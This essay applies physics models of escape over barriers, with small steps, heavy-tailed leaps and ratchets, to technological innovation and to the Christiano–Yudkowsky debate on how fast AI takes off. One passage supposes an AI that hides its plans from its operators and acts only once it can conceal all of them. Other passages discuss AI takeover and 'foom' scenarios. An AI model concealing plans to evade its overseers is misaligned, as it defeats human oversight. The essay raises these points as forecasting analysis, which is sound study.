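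A crossing can also combine small steps with a long jump. When Capała and colleagues added Gaussian noise to heavy-tailed noise, most escapes still ended in a single long jump, but the particle tended to jump from a point nearer the barrier. Small steps had carried it part of the way up, so a shorter jump could finish the crossing. The barrier's height then mattered again, because it limits how far up the small steps can get. Here, deleting either term would lengthen the wait, which is the commenter's third option.

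Capała, Padash and colleagues (2020), in *Lévy noise-driven escape from arctangent potential wells*, found another case where both height and width matter. Their well has steep sides one unit from the centre, and the particle escapes only when it gets three units away. The ground between the steep sides and the escape point is almost flat, so a particle that lands there is pulled back only weakly and can escape through several short jumps as well as one long one.

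All these examples have one dimension, while a realistic state of the world has many. Lucarini, Serdukova and Margazoglou (2021), in *Lévy-noise versus Gaussian-noise-induced Transitions in the Ghil-Sellers Energy Balance Model*, tested both laws in a simplified climate model in which the Earth can be warm or frozen over. They made the sunlight fluctuate at random as a way to explore the model, not as a realistic description of the sun. As the noise weakened, the time spent in each climate grew exponentially when the noise was Gaussian, but only as a power law when it was heavy-tailed. The exponent of the power law matched α in all three cases they tried.

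The climate also crossed the boundary in different places under the two kinds of noise. Under Gaussian noise, freezing and thawing both crossed at the same point, where the barrier was lowest, like a pass through a mountain range. Under heavy-tailed noise, each transition crossed where the boundary was closest to its starting point, even if the barrier was higher there. Knowing the easiest gradual route may therefore not help predict the route of a leap.

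### How heavy the tail has to be

Yuan's jump lengths have a light tail. The chance that a jump is longer than y falls as exp(−y²), about as fast as in a normal distribution. The jumps beat diffusion because a typical jump is about as long as the barrier is wide. If the barrier is many typical jumps wide, whether jumps beat diffusion depends on how quickly they become rarer as they get longer.

Suppose a marble has to travel 10 units, and ignore the slope for now. If the chance of a jump longer than y is exp(−√y), a single jump of 10 is likelier than two jumps of 5 in a row, with a chance of about 4 percent compared with about 1 percent. If the chance is exp(−y²), a single jump of 10 has a chance of e<sup>−100</sup>, while ten jumps of 1 in a row have a chance of e<sup>−10</sup>, or about 1 in 22,000. In that case, if the marble gets there, it almost certainly does so in several moderate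 jumps.

Yang and Duan (2008), in *An intermediate regime for exit phenomena driven by non-Gaussian Lévy noises*, compare escape times for several kinds of tail. They cite Imkeller, Pavlyukevich and Wetzel's result for jumps with exponentially light tails and add their own for jumps slightly rarer than those of an α-stable process. The last column below applies the formulas with a noise strength of 0.01 and every unknown constant set to 1, so only large differences between its values are meaningful.

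| Chance of a jump longer than y | Escape time grows like | At σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| No jumps, diffusion only | exp(1/σ²) | 10<sup>4343</sup> |
| exp(−y²) | exp(√\|ln σ\| / σ) | 10<sup>93</sup> |
| exp(−√y) | exp(1/√σ) | 22,000 |
| 1/(y ln y) | \|ln σ\|/σ | 460 |
| 1/y, as when α = 1 | 1/σ | 100 |

When the noise is weak, even light-tailed jumps carry the marble over the barrier far faster than diffusion does, although it needs several of them. The case for a single leap requires a distribution of jump sizes whose tail falls more slowly than exponentially.

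### A staircase

So far, the marble has slid back whenever a push fell short, but a ratchet prevents this. Suppose the barrier is 12 noise units high, and take the prefactor as the unit of time. Crossing the barrier in one climb takes e<sup>12</sup> time units, or about 163,000.

Now divide the slope into four stages of 3 noise units, each ending in a ledge that holds the marble for good. Each stage takes e<sup>3</sup>, or about 20 time units, so the whole crossing takes 4e<sup>3</sup>, or about 80. If the time unit is a day, the ledges reduce the wait from 446 years to less than twelve weeks. The times for the four stages add up because the marble keeps its progress at each ledge, whereas without ledges it would have to clear all four stages in one run, and their difficulties would multiply.

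Suppose also that a leap long enough to clear the whole barrier arrives once in 10,000 time units on average, or about every 27 years. The leap comes before a successful climb about 94 percent of the time without ledges, but less than 1 percent of the time with them. A single climb without ledges is faster than a leap only if the barrier is lower than about 9.2 noise units, since e<sup>9.2</sup> is about 10,000.

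This calculation assumes that every stage has the same prefactor as the single climb, and that the marble never falls back from a ledge. The first assumption makes little difference, because even if each stage took ten times as long, climbing the staircase would take 800 time units, still far less than the wait for a leap.

The second assumption matters a great deal. Suppose each ledge has a raised lip on its downhill side, and the marble can slip back over the lip to the ledge below. The higher the lip, the better the ledge holds:

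| Height of the lip, in noise units | Mean time to cross |
|---|---|
| Too high to slip over | 80 |
| 3 | 200 |
| 2 | 940 |
| 1 | 10,800 |
| 0 | 180,000 |

With a lip of 3, slipping back is as hard as going on, and the staircase still works well. With a lip of 1, the staircase is slightly slower than waiting for the leap. With no lip, the ledges don't help, and the crossing takes about as long as the single climb.

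Ledges shorten the wait much less for a marble that moves only by heavy-tailed jumps. They let it cross in several shorter jumps, but with α equal to 1, jumps a quarter as long are only four times as common. If the four ledges are evenly spaced and hold perfectly, and only upward jumps count, the mean wait falls from 10,000 time units to about 5,700. The same ledges cut the wait by a factor of about 2,000 for a marble that climbs in small steps.

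The gradualist in the commenter's account expects "diffusion and ratcheting" to overcome barriers, and nearly all of the advantage in this example comes from the ratcheting. Whether small steps or a leap carries a system over a high barrier therefore depends on whether there are stable intermediate positions, where partial progress isn't lost. A gradualist has to show that such positions exist, while someone who expects a leap has to explain why they don't, or why large enough leaps would happen more often than about once in 80 time units.

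## What are the barrier, the noise and the ratchet in real technology?

When we look for stable intermediate positions in technology, the marble's position stands for the design that people currently use. Lower ground means a better design, because inventors move towards what works just as the marble rolls downhill. A ridge is therefore a set of worse designs between two better ones. Economists usually turn this picture upside down, so that firms climb towards peaks and the barrier is a valley between one peak and a higher one.

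Some barriers are fixed costs, such as a chip factory that earns nothing until it is complete. Others arise when a design has to get worse before it can improve. For example, a company that rewrites its software from scratch may spend a year with a slower and less reliable product than its old one. A barrier can also arise when parts are useless until all of them work, as a lift is useless without a brake.

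The physics of noise fits fixed costs worst, because a funder can overcome one by deciding to pay. Luck matters more when an invention has interlocking parts, and so does whether a team can keep a finished part while it works on the others. Suppose an invention needs four parts, and an attempt at any one of them succeeds one time in ten. A team needs 10,000 attempts on average if it must get all four right in the same attempt, but only 40 if it can set aside each working part and move on to the next, for the same reason that ledges help the marble.

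The noise is the variety of what researchers try. It grows with the number of researchers and with how much their attempts differ, so a thousand laboratories that copy one method produce less noise than a thousand that try different ones.

Several things in technology act as ratchets. Publication lets other people start from a result, revenue from a product can fund its next version, and an automated process can keep a change to a program only if the new code scores better on a test. Ratchets can also slip, and *Synthesis of innovation and obsolescence* (Lee, Kempes and colleagues, 2025) gives Roman cement and Damascus steel as possible examples of techniques that people lost for good.

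A strict ratchet can also prevent progress. The marble crosses a ridge because noise sometimes pushes it uphill, but a rule that accepts only improvements forbids such moves. It rejects a slightly worse intermediate design just as it rejects a terrible one, so the difficulty of crossing depends on the barrier's width (the number of things someone has to change at once) rather than its height. Publication is less strict than an automated test, because researchers can publish a promising part before it outperforms existing methods.

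### Near and distant search

Kauffman, Lobo and Macready (1998), in *Optimal Search on a Technology Landscape*, used a model to ask how far from its current method a firm should look for a better one. Their US patent filing, Kauffman, Lobo and MacReady (2001), *Method for optimal search on a technology landscape*, gives the model's rules in full.

A firm's production recipe has N operations, which we can picture as knobs. Each knob contributes to the firm's efficiency, and its contribution depends on its own setting and perhaps on the settings of others. The distance between two recipes is the number of knobs the firm must turn to get from one to the other. On each try, the firm samples a recipe at some distance and adopts it only if it is more efficient than the current one.

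If the knobs don't affect one another, each has its own best setting, so turning one knob at a time leads to the best recipe without crossing any barriers. The more the knobs interact, the more separate peaks there are. In the extreme case, where every knob affects every other, turning one knob changes the efficiency to a value unrelated to the previous one.

Kauffman and colleagues simulated recipes with 100 knobs, each with two settings, and sampled 5,000 recipes for each number of knobs changed. A firm of average efficiency that picked the best of six tries did best by changing about 50 knobs when the knobs were independent, but only about 5 when each contribution to efficiency depended on five knobs. Highly efficient firms did best by changing very few knobs.

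Their mathematical version shows why. It measures efficiency in standard deviations from the average recipe, and ρ is the correlation between the efficiencies of recipes that differ by one knob. If the current recipe has efficiency z, recipes that differ from it by d knobs have a mean efficiency of zρ<sup>d</sup> and a variance of 1 − ρ<sup>2d</sup>. Distant recipes therefore vary more in efficiency, but their mean is closer to average. The table uses a ρ of 0.9, ignores the cost of searching and counts a failed try as a gain of zero.

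| Knobs changed | Mean gain per try, from z = 0 | Mean gain per try, from z = 3 | Chance of any gain, from z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.064 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.006 | 1.9% |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.0004 | 0.14% |

A firm with an average recipe gains more than twice as much per try by changing 50 knobs as by changing one, but for a firm with an excellent recipe, changing one knob is about 160 times as productive as changing 50. The model predicts large advances early in a technology's life and smaller and smaller ones later. Kauffman and colleagues mention the strange variety of early bicycles as an illustration, but they studied the model with simulations and mathematics and did not fit it to an industry's record.

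Either camp could apply this to AI. If today's methods are already close to the best possible, further progress should come in small steps. If they are mediocre, trying very different methods may still produce large improvements. Nobody knows how good the best possible methods are.

The physics of leaping does not fully carry over to this landscape. On a line, any jump in the right direction that is longer than the barrier lands beyond it, but with 100 knobs a long jump can land almost anywhere. Suppose that turning one particular set of knobs together would improve the recipe, while turning only some of them would make it worse. A random choice of two knobs finds the right pair once in 4,950 tries on average, and a random choice of five finds the right group once in about 75 million. For heavy-tailed jumps on a line with α equal to 1, doubling the barrier's width only doubled the wait. Blind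 leaps across wide barriers in technology should be far rarer than the line model predicts, unless there are many good places to land.

### Large bursts from local search

An advance can have a large effect without being a long jump. In *A Percolation Model of Innovation in Complex Technology*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2002) model researchers who search only near the best current practice and still produce bursts of innovation.

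Percolation theory studies grids whose cells are open or closed at random. When few cells are open, they form small islands. Above a critical share, about 59 percent on a large square grid whose cells connect through their sides, an open path runs all the way across. In the model, the cells are possible technologies, and researchers search at random within a fixed radius of the frontier. They can get stuck when nothing usable is within reach. A wider radius makes this less likely and raises the average rate of innovation, up to a plateau. The later version, *A percolation model of innovation in complex technology spaces* (2005), adds that in richer environments innovation is slower at intermediate radii than at short or long ones, because researchers duplicate one another's work.

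A small advance can cause a burst when many technologies depend on it. If engineers already know how to build a dozen devices that all need a slightly better battery than anyone can make, all twelve become usable at once when that battery arrives. Similarly, near the critical share, a single missing cell can separate very large regions of the grid. In the simulations, the sizes of innovations near this share resembled a Pareto distribution with infinite variance. In a Pareto distribution, the chance of exceeding a size y falls as 1/y<sup>α</sup>, and this heavy tail keeps large jumps from blending into diffusion. When more cells were open, the sizes looked lognormal, meaning that their logarithms followed a normal distribution.

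Silverberg and Verspagen designed this model to account for general patterns, such as the clustering of innovations in time. *The size distribution of innovations revisited* (Silverberg and Verspagen, 2004) uses data on individual innovations instead. They found that α was around 0.7 when they measured importance by financial returns, using patent holders' own valuations and Harvard's licence income, and between 3 and 5 when they used citations from later patents.

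With α at 0.7, an innovation ten times as large is only five times as rare, and the largest one can be about as large as all the others combined. With α at 4, an innovation ten times as large is 10,000 times as rare, and the total of many innovations behaves much like diffusion. The financial data fit the jump view and the citation data fit gradualism, although both describe patented inventions. Neither dataset measures technical capability. For example, a small improvement to a drug that millions of people take can earn more than a major technical advance in a tiny market.

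*The Adder Model 1.0.0*, a computer model of invention, is based on the claim that radical breakthroughs require much smaller conceptual leaps than they appear to. According to its description, several famous breakthroughs consist of small steps that seemed logical, even self-evident, to the people who took them. Inventions that nobody uses can still serve as building blocks for later ones, so a small addition can occasionally have a radical effect.

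This is plausible but hard to test, because steps often look obvious in hindsight and there is no unit for conceptual distance. Even if the claim is right, it supports gradualism less than it might seem to. The better battery is a small change in design but a jump in what people can do, and takeoff thresholds usually concern the latter. Someone who watched every design change might still not notice which one mattered.

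### Keeping the best draw

In Kortum's (1994) *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, researchers have ideas at random times, and the quality of each idea is a random draw from a distribution. The researcher patents an idea if it beats every earlier idea for the same product, and otherwise the idea has no effect.

In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) notes that American research employment had grown sixfold over four decades, while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant. He explains this with a model in which researchers need more and more draws to beat the best technique as it improves.

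A constant flow of patents produces steady growth only if the average patent is a constant percentage improvement. Kortum shows that this requires the quality of new ideas to follow a Pareto distribution. If X is the lowest possible quality and A is the best so far, a new idea beats A with probability (X/A)<sup>θ</sup>, where a larger θ means a thinner tail. *Innovation as a search process*, a teaching note on the model, derives an average proportional improvement of 1/(θ − 1), however advanced the technology already is.

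When θ is 5, the average improvement is 25 percent, about 3 percent of improvements at least double the quality, and one in 100,000 multiplies it by ten or more. Each time A doubles, a new idea becomes 1/32 as likely to be an improvement.

When Kortum set his model's parameters to match national statistics on the growth of research employment and productivity, the model overpredicted the share of resources that goes into research. He could match that share by using existing estimates of how strongly productivity responds to research, but industrial research then explained only 10 to 20 percent of productivity growth.

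This comparison provides little evidence about single breakthroughs. Kortum assumes so many products that their random jumps average out into smooth growth for the whole economy, so we can't use that growth to predict how one decisive product will arrive. He also inferred the Pareto distribution from aggregate trends, without measuring the sizes of individual advances.

Under the best-draw rule, the best idea so far is never lost. But if every idea comes from the same distribution, it doesn't affect the hitting time, which is the wait for an idea above a given threshold. Suppose θ is 5 and one idea in ten beats today's best. An idea at least ten times as good as today's best then comes once in a million ideas. That rate stays the same after somebody finds an idea five times as good.

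The teaching note changes this by letting researchers learn, so that X, the lowest quality they would think of, rises in proportion to the quality of the best existing technique. One idea in ten still beats the current best, and researchers reach the tenfold improvement after about 125 ideas on average, through twelve or thirteen successive advances. This ratchet saves so much time because each advance gives researchers a better starting point for their next search, and merely keeping the best technique found so far would not save any.

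On a logarithmic scale, this version with learning is a pure-jump Lévy process whose jump sizes have an exponential tail. It falls on the boundary between the two camps' preferred cases. The chance that an advance is at least fourfold equals the chance that two advances in a row are each at least twofold.

In *Simulation of technological progress (work in progress)*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, simulates inventions that speed up later inventions. Each research project is a list of tasks. Finishing a project generates random speeds for a random set of tasks, and civilisation adopts any that are faster than its current ones. Projects also make new kinds of task possible. The number of completed projects typically grew exponentially or faster, and sometimes steady exponential growth rather quickly became near-vertical. The share of tasks that research had sped up rose from 0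 to 100 percent in a jumpy but roughly straight line.

The same simulated history can therefore look explosive on one measure and linear on another. Accumulated gains can produce an explosion without any single enormous invention, even in runs where research effort didn't grow with progress. But Kokotajlo made only a handful of runs, didn't try hard to produce a slowdown, and worried that the results depended on the distributions he chose. Those were typically exponential, so the simulation is a poor guide to a world where the distributions have heavier tails. He also drew the inputs at random instead of fitting them to historical data.

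### Where the analogy strains

The most basic objection is that no one has measured a potential for technology. Lee and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed definition of innovation and still debate what it means for a possibility to be one step away. Researchers cannot observe everything people try, partly because firms keep some techniques secret, so they use proxies such as citations and productivity.

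This rules out using Kramers' law to date a breakthrough, since even a small error in the barrier's height would cause a large error in the date. The argument about ratchets depends less on a potential. The four-part invention needs fewer attempts when finished parts are preserved, and the researchers in Kortum's model advance faster when they learn from the best technique. Neither example includes a slope or a height.

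Another objection is that researchers choose where to search, unlike a marble moving at random. In Kortum's model, researchers can't choose which product to improve, which he calls a strong assumption. The firm in Kauffman and colleagues' model chooses how far to search, but not in which direction. Hovhannisian's *Breadth and depth of search on a technology landscape* lets searchers consider a number of directions and see some way ahead in each. A team that can see two moves ahead may temporarily accept a worse design and so cross a valley that would stop a firm that accepts only improvements.

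Aiming can shorten either route, so it doesn't necessarily favour small steps over a leap. With a good theory, researchers may know which five knobs to turn, and a leap that would have taken 75 million blind tries may then take a few dozen. In the model, aiming turns some of the noise into drift. Which of several reasonable plans will work remains random, and how much that matters depends on how far ahead researchers can see compared with the width of the barrier.

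Success also changes the landscape. Lee and colleagues build their framework around the idea that innovations open up some possibilities and make others obsolete. An advance in one field can remove a barrier in another, and a ledge can disappear when the last supplier of an old component closes. A model can represent such changes by letting drift and noise depend on the state, but the changes weaken inferences from past failure. Thirty years without a crossing imply a low crossing rate only if the barrier and the search methods have stayed much the same.

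Despite these objections, we can still compare particular thresholds by asking whether unfinished work is useful and whether the next attempt can build on it. A translation program that gets nine sentences in ten right already has users, whose payments and corrections can help its makers improve it. An autopilot that fails one landing in ten has no passengers, so its developers can build on their progress only if somebody pays them to keep practising in a simulator.

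## Why expect AI to arrive by steps, and why by a leap?

Christiano's case for gradual progress implies that AI is more like the translation program than the autopilot. In his 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, he argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, which will raise economic growth and military power almost as much. If a company could raise money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could have raised half as much from investors to train one that would merely transform it, and made enormous profits in the meantime.

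In the barrier model, the view that AI will arrive by steps is a claim that there are intermediate stages all the way up the barrier, and that each stage supports the work needed to reach the next.

### Is a nearly finished AI nearly as useful?

Yudkowsky agrees that a slightly worse AI will come first, but doesn't think it has to matter. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, he wrote that an earlier system may contain 19 of the 20 insights behind a later one without having 95 percent of its intelligence, let alone 95 percent of its effect on the world. AlphaFold, DeepMind's first program for predicting protein shapes, foreshadowed AlphaFold 2, but by his account only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other methods.

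A gradual gain in ability can also change behaviour abruptly. An AI that can hide 95 percent of its plans from its operators has a reason to do nothing suspicious, but it becomes free to act once it can hide the remaining 5 percent.

Regulation can make partial progress worthless too. A program that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time if approval takes years. Yudkowsky thinks much of the economy works this way and rewards only inventions powerful enough to get around the rules. He gives the example of Bitcoin, arguing that a slightly better version of earlier digital money would still have been illegal. Christiano replied that AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment, and that the whole world was unlikely to refuse to build them.

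Feedback can also make a small difference in design matter enormously. Yudkowsky compares self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, an early reactor in which neutrons set off reactions that release more neutrons. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 999 in the next generation, almost none remain after 10,000 generations, but if they produce 1,001, the population grows about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky concedes that an almost critical pile existed before the first critical one, but only by about an hour.

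Christiano expects AI to overtake human researchers when the two are about equally fast, so AI would then take something like a year to double its impact, not ten seconds. The analogy with the pile partly supports him. Suppose each improvement that people make to AI lets the AI make k further improvements on average, and each of those leads to k more. As long as k is below 1, every human improvement produces 1/(1 − k) improvements in total. AI doubles the pace of progress when k is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten when k is 0.9, and anyone measuring the pace would notice.

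How much warning this gives depends on how k rises. If k rises by 0.1 a year, the doubling comes five years before the threshold, but there is no warning if one new design raises k from 0.3 to 1.1.

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, offers a different reply to the idea that value appears suddenly. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do intellectual work about as broadly as people can. AI Impacts gives the hypothetical example of guns that become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres per second, when existing guns manage only 100. Manufacturers would pay up to nearly a hundred times as much per gun to reach 500, so bullet speed could jump without a jump in value for money. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern, since their explosive power per unit of mass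 jumped but their cost-effectiveness did not obviously do so.

AI Impacts says it doesn't know how well the evidence supports this argument. The argument also requires manufacturers to know where the threshold is and roughly how to reach it. If only one manufacturer knows, the others don't spend money on the race, and the one who knows can reach the threshold cheaply.

### Smooth on which graph?

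Yudkowsky predicted that, however suddenly AI arrives, people will look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed it. He thinks some part of the process is always continuous, but people may learn which part only afterwards. For example, AlphaGo contained few new ideas compared with earlier AI, so progress in techniques would look smooth on a graph even though progress in playing strength would not.

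When Christiano asked whether one could measure the speed of AI progress, Yudkowsky asked what the vertical axis would be. Christiano suggested the computing power needed for a given task, which falls as methods improve, or the quality of results possible on a fixed budget. For Go, he would plot Elo ratings, a standard measure of playing strength, against time or research spending. Yudkowsky thought the measure of computing power would be interesting but not obviously relevant to anything important.

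Suppose a job has twenty steps and an AI must get all of them right. If it gets each step right 80 percent of the time, it finishes about 1 percent of jobs. At 90 percent it finishes 12 percent, and at 99 percent it finishes 82 percent. Modest progress in reliability per step can therefore take the AI from finishing almost no jobs to a rapid rise in the share it finishes.

A forecaster who knew about the twenty steps could have predicted that rise. But researchers at Google DeepMind, who made their own case for continuity in April 2025, acknowledge that people may look for a smoother measure only after the one they cared about has risen suddenly. Yudkowsky's point is therefore stronger as an argument against forecasting from trend lines than as evidence that the underlying technology jumps.

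### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's main evidence that a small change can have huge effects is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of human "brain tech" but well under 10 percent of human impact on the environment. Human brains evolved to chip hand axes and outwit other humans, and much the same brains later designed nuclear power stations. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so he concludes that a small addition to a mind can bring many abilities at once. In the model, this argument concerns the size of jumps, as does the example of the slightly better battery that makes a dozen devices possible.

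Christiano answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, and features that nobody is optimising often change rapidly. AI developers will be optimising for usefulness throughout, so if general intelligence is useful, he expects them to build a weak form of it early. AI Impacts adds that humans may not have been so far ahead of earlier hominids in short-term physical and social success, which evolution did select for. Our later success may owe more to groups sharing innovations through language than to individual intelligence. On this view, a designer who aimed for human-like success could build minds with chimpanzee-sized brains that resembled ours but did somewhat worse.

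Yudkowsky finds it plausible that the first general AI will be weaker than a human. But developers could then give it a hundred times as much computing power, which evolution could not do for the first humans. AI Impacts replies that if extra hardware brings such large gains, developers will already be using a lot of it by then. This is persuasive if the benefit of scale is visible before AI becomes general, but if it appears only afterwards, developers have no reason to buy the hardware in advance.

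The human case is also a problem for general arguments against a leap. A reader of *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2*, a post arguing that explosive self-improvement is unlikely, objected that if the efficiency of brains and the predictable resource requirements of intelligence rule out AI far surpassing humans, they should also have ruled out humans far surpassing other animals.

However, the jump rate is hard to estimate from one case. The leap was also sudden only relative to the pace of evolution. Yudkowsky notes that humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own mental systems to barely being able to build AI. He treats this as a very short time in evolutionary terms, equivalent to a month or even an hour of AI development. This assumes AI will outpace its developers by roughly the same factor as human culture outpaced evolution, and that assumption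 is a large part of what Christiano disputes.

### Do crowded fields run out of large gains?

In the later sessions between Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, Christiano based his view on two beliefs, that making something valuable generally takes a lot of work and that larger potential returns generally attract more people. The more people have already searched a field, the less likely a small idea is to make a large difference. This affects both the rate and the size of jumps, because a crowd finds the easy large gains early and leaves smaller ones.

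He explained AlphaGo's jump by noting that individual programmers had set the standard in Go until a large laboratory took over, and even so he thought the jump was worth only a few years of progress. He expected AI companies to be investing trillions of dollars before AGI arrived, which would leave no comparable gap for a newcomer to fill. He said it would move him towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending leapt from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

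A commenter later asked Christiano about new algorithms, which can suddenly and greatly reduce the resources a task needs. Christiano guessed that about 10 percent of "log-space progress on problems people care about" comes from big jumps and 90 percent from relatively smooth improvements. He added that the share from jumps would be lower for problems people care about more.

Progress measured on a log scale counts every doubling equally. If a technology has improved a thousandfold, jumps would have contributed a factor of about 2 and smooth improvements about 500. Without the jumps, twenty years of progress would have taken about twenty-two, so jumps would barely change the average arrival date.

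But this share depends on the jump rate multiplied by the jump size, so it doesn't determine either one. In 200 years of progress, a 10 percent share could come from twenty jumps worth a year each or one jump worth twenty years. If the threshold is twenty years away, a forecaster can mostly ignore one-year jumps, but a twenty-year jump would cross it at once.

Another commenter objected that technologies which come from nowhere to overtake the competition can be rare and still matter enormously, because the impact of new technologies has a heavy tail. Christiano's number is a share of progress, not of technologies, so an accurate estimate would already include the rare technologies with enormous impact. The objection still has some merit, because a record of ordinary length may not contain any of them.

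Google DeepMind researchers argue that jumps in parts of a field may not add up to a jump in the whole. When people put great effort into improving something, the research splits into many streams, each on a separate subproblem. Some subproblems are complements, which means overall progress needs all of them, so a leap in one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If a research project has ten stages of one day each, an AI that does one stage a hundred times faster only cuts the total from ten days to about nine. Other subproblems are substitutes, which means overall progress is the sum of many contributions. Good luck in one stream then partly cancels bad luck in another, which also makes overall jumps smaller.

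The effect of bottlenecks reverses when only one is left. Once AI has made nine of the ten stages a hundred times faster, the project takes 1.09 days, nearly all of it in the last stage. Speeding up that stage by the same factor makes the whole project about eleven times faster. Yudkowsky raised a similar case when he asked what would happen if AI sped up all of research except the journal editors. Christiano accepted that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if, for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities, people could not or would not use it to speed up AI research, and then one day became willing to.

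Averaging also works only under certain conditions. It fails if the contributions have a heavy enough tail, as with the financial returns that Silverberg and Verspagen studied, or if one idea improves many streams at once. DeepMind's researchers expect progress in different streams to be at least partly independent, but they acknowledge that a large enough paradigm shift could create an entirely new set of subproblems.

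They also measure continuity against inputs such as computing power, data and research effort. They think AI that automates AI research could well cause a large jump in progress as measured against calendar time, because research effort would grow so fast.

### The Wright brothers and the start-ups

Both sides cite the Wright brothers as support. Yudkowsky sees the 1903 Flyer as a strange prototype that succeeded outside the main area of investment. The brothers had built earlier machines, but none was a version of the Flyer that flew 80 percent slower. They also concentrated on stability and built a wind tunnel. Christiano sees the Flyer as a jump in something that had little value yet. Aeroplanes had to get much better before they mattered, and as they improved, aviation became more like an ordinary industry. He thinks the low value of the first aeroplanes also explains why so few people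 were working on them.

The two accounts describe different thresholds. A small team quickly achieved controlled flight, which has few useful intermediate stages, while whole industries took decades to work through the many stages of making passenger flight profitable. Which threshold AI resembles depends on what the first AGI can do. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argued in the sessions with Christiano and colleagues that no general law makes first versions weak. A prototype's impact depends on how it physically works, and was small for the first aeroplane but very large for the first nuclear weapons.

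Bensinger took Yudkowsky to mean that the brothers knew a secret in the investor Peter Thiel's sense, something that people could find out but few have. Yudkowsky applies the idea to AGI, and thinks Christiano's view requires a world without important secrets about it. In such a world, nobody could spend $1 billion on the crucial path before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky doubts that markets are so well informed, and argued that if they were, vaccine factories would have been ready before Covid-19 arrived. He added that even in industries where rivals invest billions, a company like the chip manufacturer TSMC can be ahead of everyone else.

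Bensinger guessed that in Christiano's version, nearly everyone knew where the treasure was and that it wouldn't make them rich. Christiano's own answer was milder. He said the brothers knew a bit that others didn't, but that a bit is rarely enough to produce something valuable. In the model, this is a disagreement about the jump rate, because finding a valuable secret causes a jump.

Start-ups look like a better test, since many people try to get rich from them. Yudkowsky asked where to find an earlier company that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. He asked the same about a cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin, lacked only one of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

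These examples show that nearly identical ideas can have very different commercial results. They are weaker evidence about technology, because a shop or a currency becomes more attractive as more people use it, so a slightly better one can take most of the market. Amazon also passed through the intermediate sizes as it grew, even though there may never have been a rival with a tenth of its value.

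A commenter on LessWrong used start-ups to make a more damaging objection. Successful start-ups beat large companies in markets where everyone wants the profits, so Christiano's model seems to rule out their success. A defender could reply that the start-up's particular niche wasn't crowded. But after a sudden AI takeoff, the defender could also say that AI was a crowded field while "Technology X", the new method behind the takeoff, was not. If people can choose a field's boundaries after the event, no leap can count as evidence against the model.

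Christiano answered that the field should be defined by its purpose instead of its method. He would be surprised if a technology that few people had worked on rapidly overtook the best existing way of doing something people care about a lot, even something as broad as making money. He accepts that this happens sometimes, but he thinks start-ups that make rapid, unpredictable progress towards a technological goal account for a very small share of all progress. Defining the field by purpose makes his claim testable if forecasters name the purpose in advance. For takeoff, a natural choice would be AI research, where a new method would count as a jump no matter how few people had worked on it.

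### A new paradigm from a small group

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, defends a version of the scenario that Christiano finds least plausible. In its older form, a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months, with very little computing power. "Foom" is the nickname for this explosive improvement. Byrnes writes that most AI safety researchers consider the scenario somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified".

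Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disagrees with them mainly because he expects a very different kind of AI. They expect large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to develop into superintelligence. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that it will come from "brain-like AGI" instead. Smooth progress in language models is therefore weak evidence against his forecast, because it is the drift of a technology that he expects brain-like AGI to overtake.

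Byrnes also thinks the new paradigm will have almost no useful intermediate stages. Once it does anything impressive that resembles general intelligence, he expects superintelligence to take at most another 30 person-years of research, or a year for a team of thirty. He reasons that many parts of the human brain do essential work, so a system that lacks some of them won't seem impressive, let alone be a moderately useful AGI. The barrier would then resemble the invention whose four parts are useless until all of them work, except that researchers could keep the finished parts.

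A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* objected that Christiano's arguments apply to new paradigms too, and wasn't persuaded that so little research separates seemingly irrelevant systems from superintelligence. Christiano had already written that he expects a new paradigm usually to start out worse than the existing method and improve faster. In a large field, he expects people to notice and start investing heavily before it catches up.

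Suppose the existing method scores 100 and improves by 10 percent a year, while a new one scores 1 and doubles every year. The new method takes the lead after nearly eight years, and anyone who has measured both can predict this. At the crossover, the growth rate of the best available score rises from 10 to 100 percent a year, but the score itself doesn't jump, so the model only needs a change in drift.

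This warning depends on somebody publishing the early scores. If the developers of the new method kept it secret for nine years, the best public score would jump from about 236 to 512 on the day they announced it. Christiano acknowledges that private projects might put in 20 person-years before announcing anything, although he thought such surprises were becoming rarer. But 20 person-years is within Byrnes's range, so if Byrnes is right, a project of that size could get from its first impressive result to superintelligence without telling anyone.

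Public early versions of a technology don't guarantee attention either. Another commenter pointed out that poor cars existed for years while investors in horses took little notice. Because few people had invested in cars, there was more room for rapid improvement once money moved into them.

### Is AI a special case?

AI Impacts considered whether AI is more likely than other technologies to produce a discontinuity, meaning an advance that takes some measure of progress well above its earlier trend. It judged that discontinuities equal to more than about ten years of progress at the earlier rate are rare in technology generally. It then reviewed eleven arguments that AI is different, including arguments based on chimpanzees and on sudden payoffs. The table shows most of the others.

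| Why AI might leap | AI Impacts' reply | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm | People have invented many simple things, and discontinuities are still rare | Jump size |
| Once one AGI exists, its owner can run a huge number of copies | The copies replace slightly worse software, so copying can enlarge a jump but not create one | Jump size |
| A new kind of technology may start at a high level | Any important new ability should also cause a jump in an older measure, such as profit | Stages |
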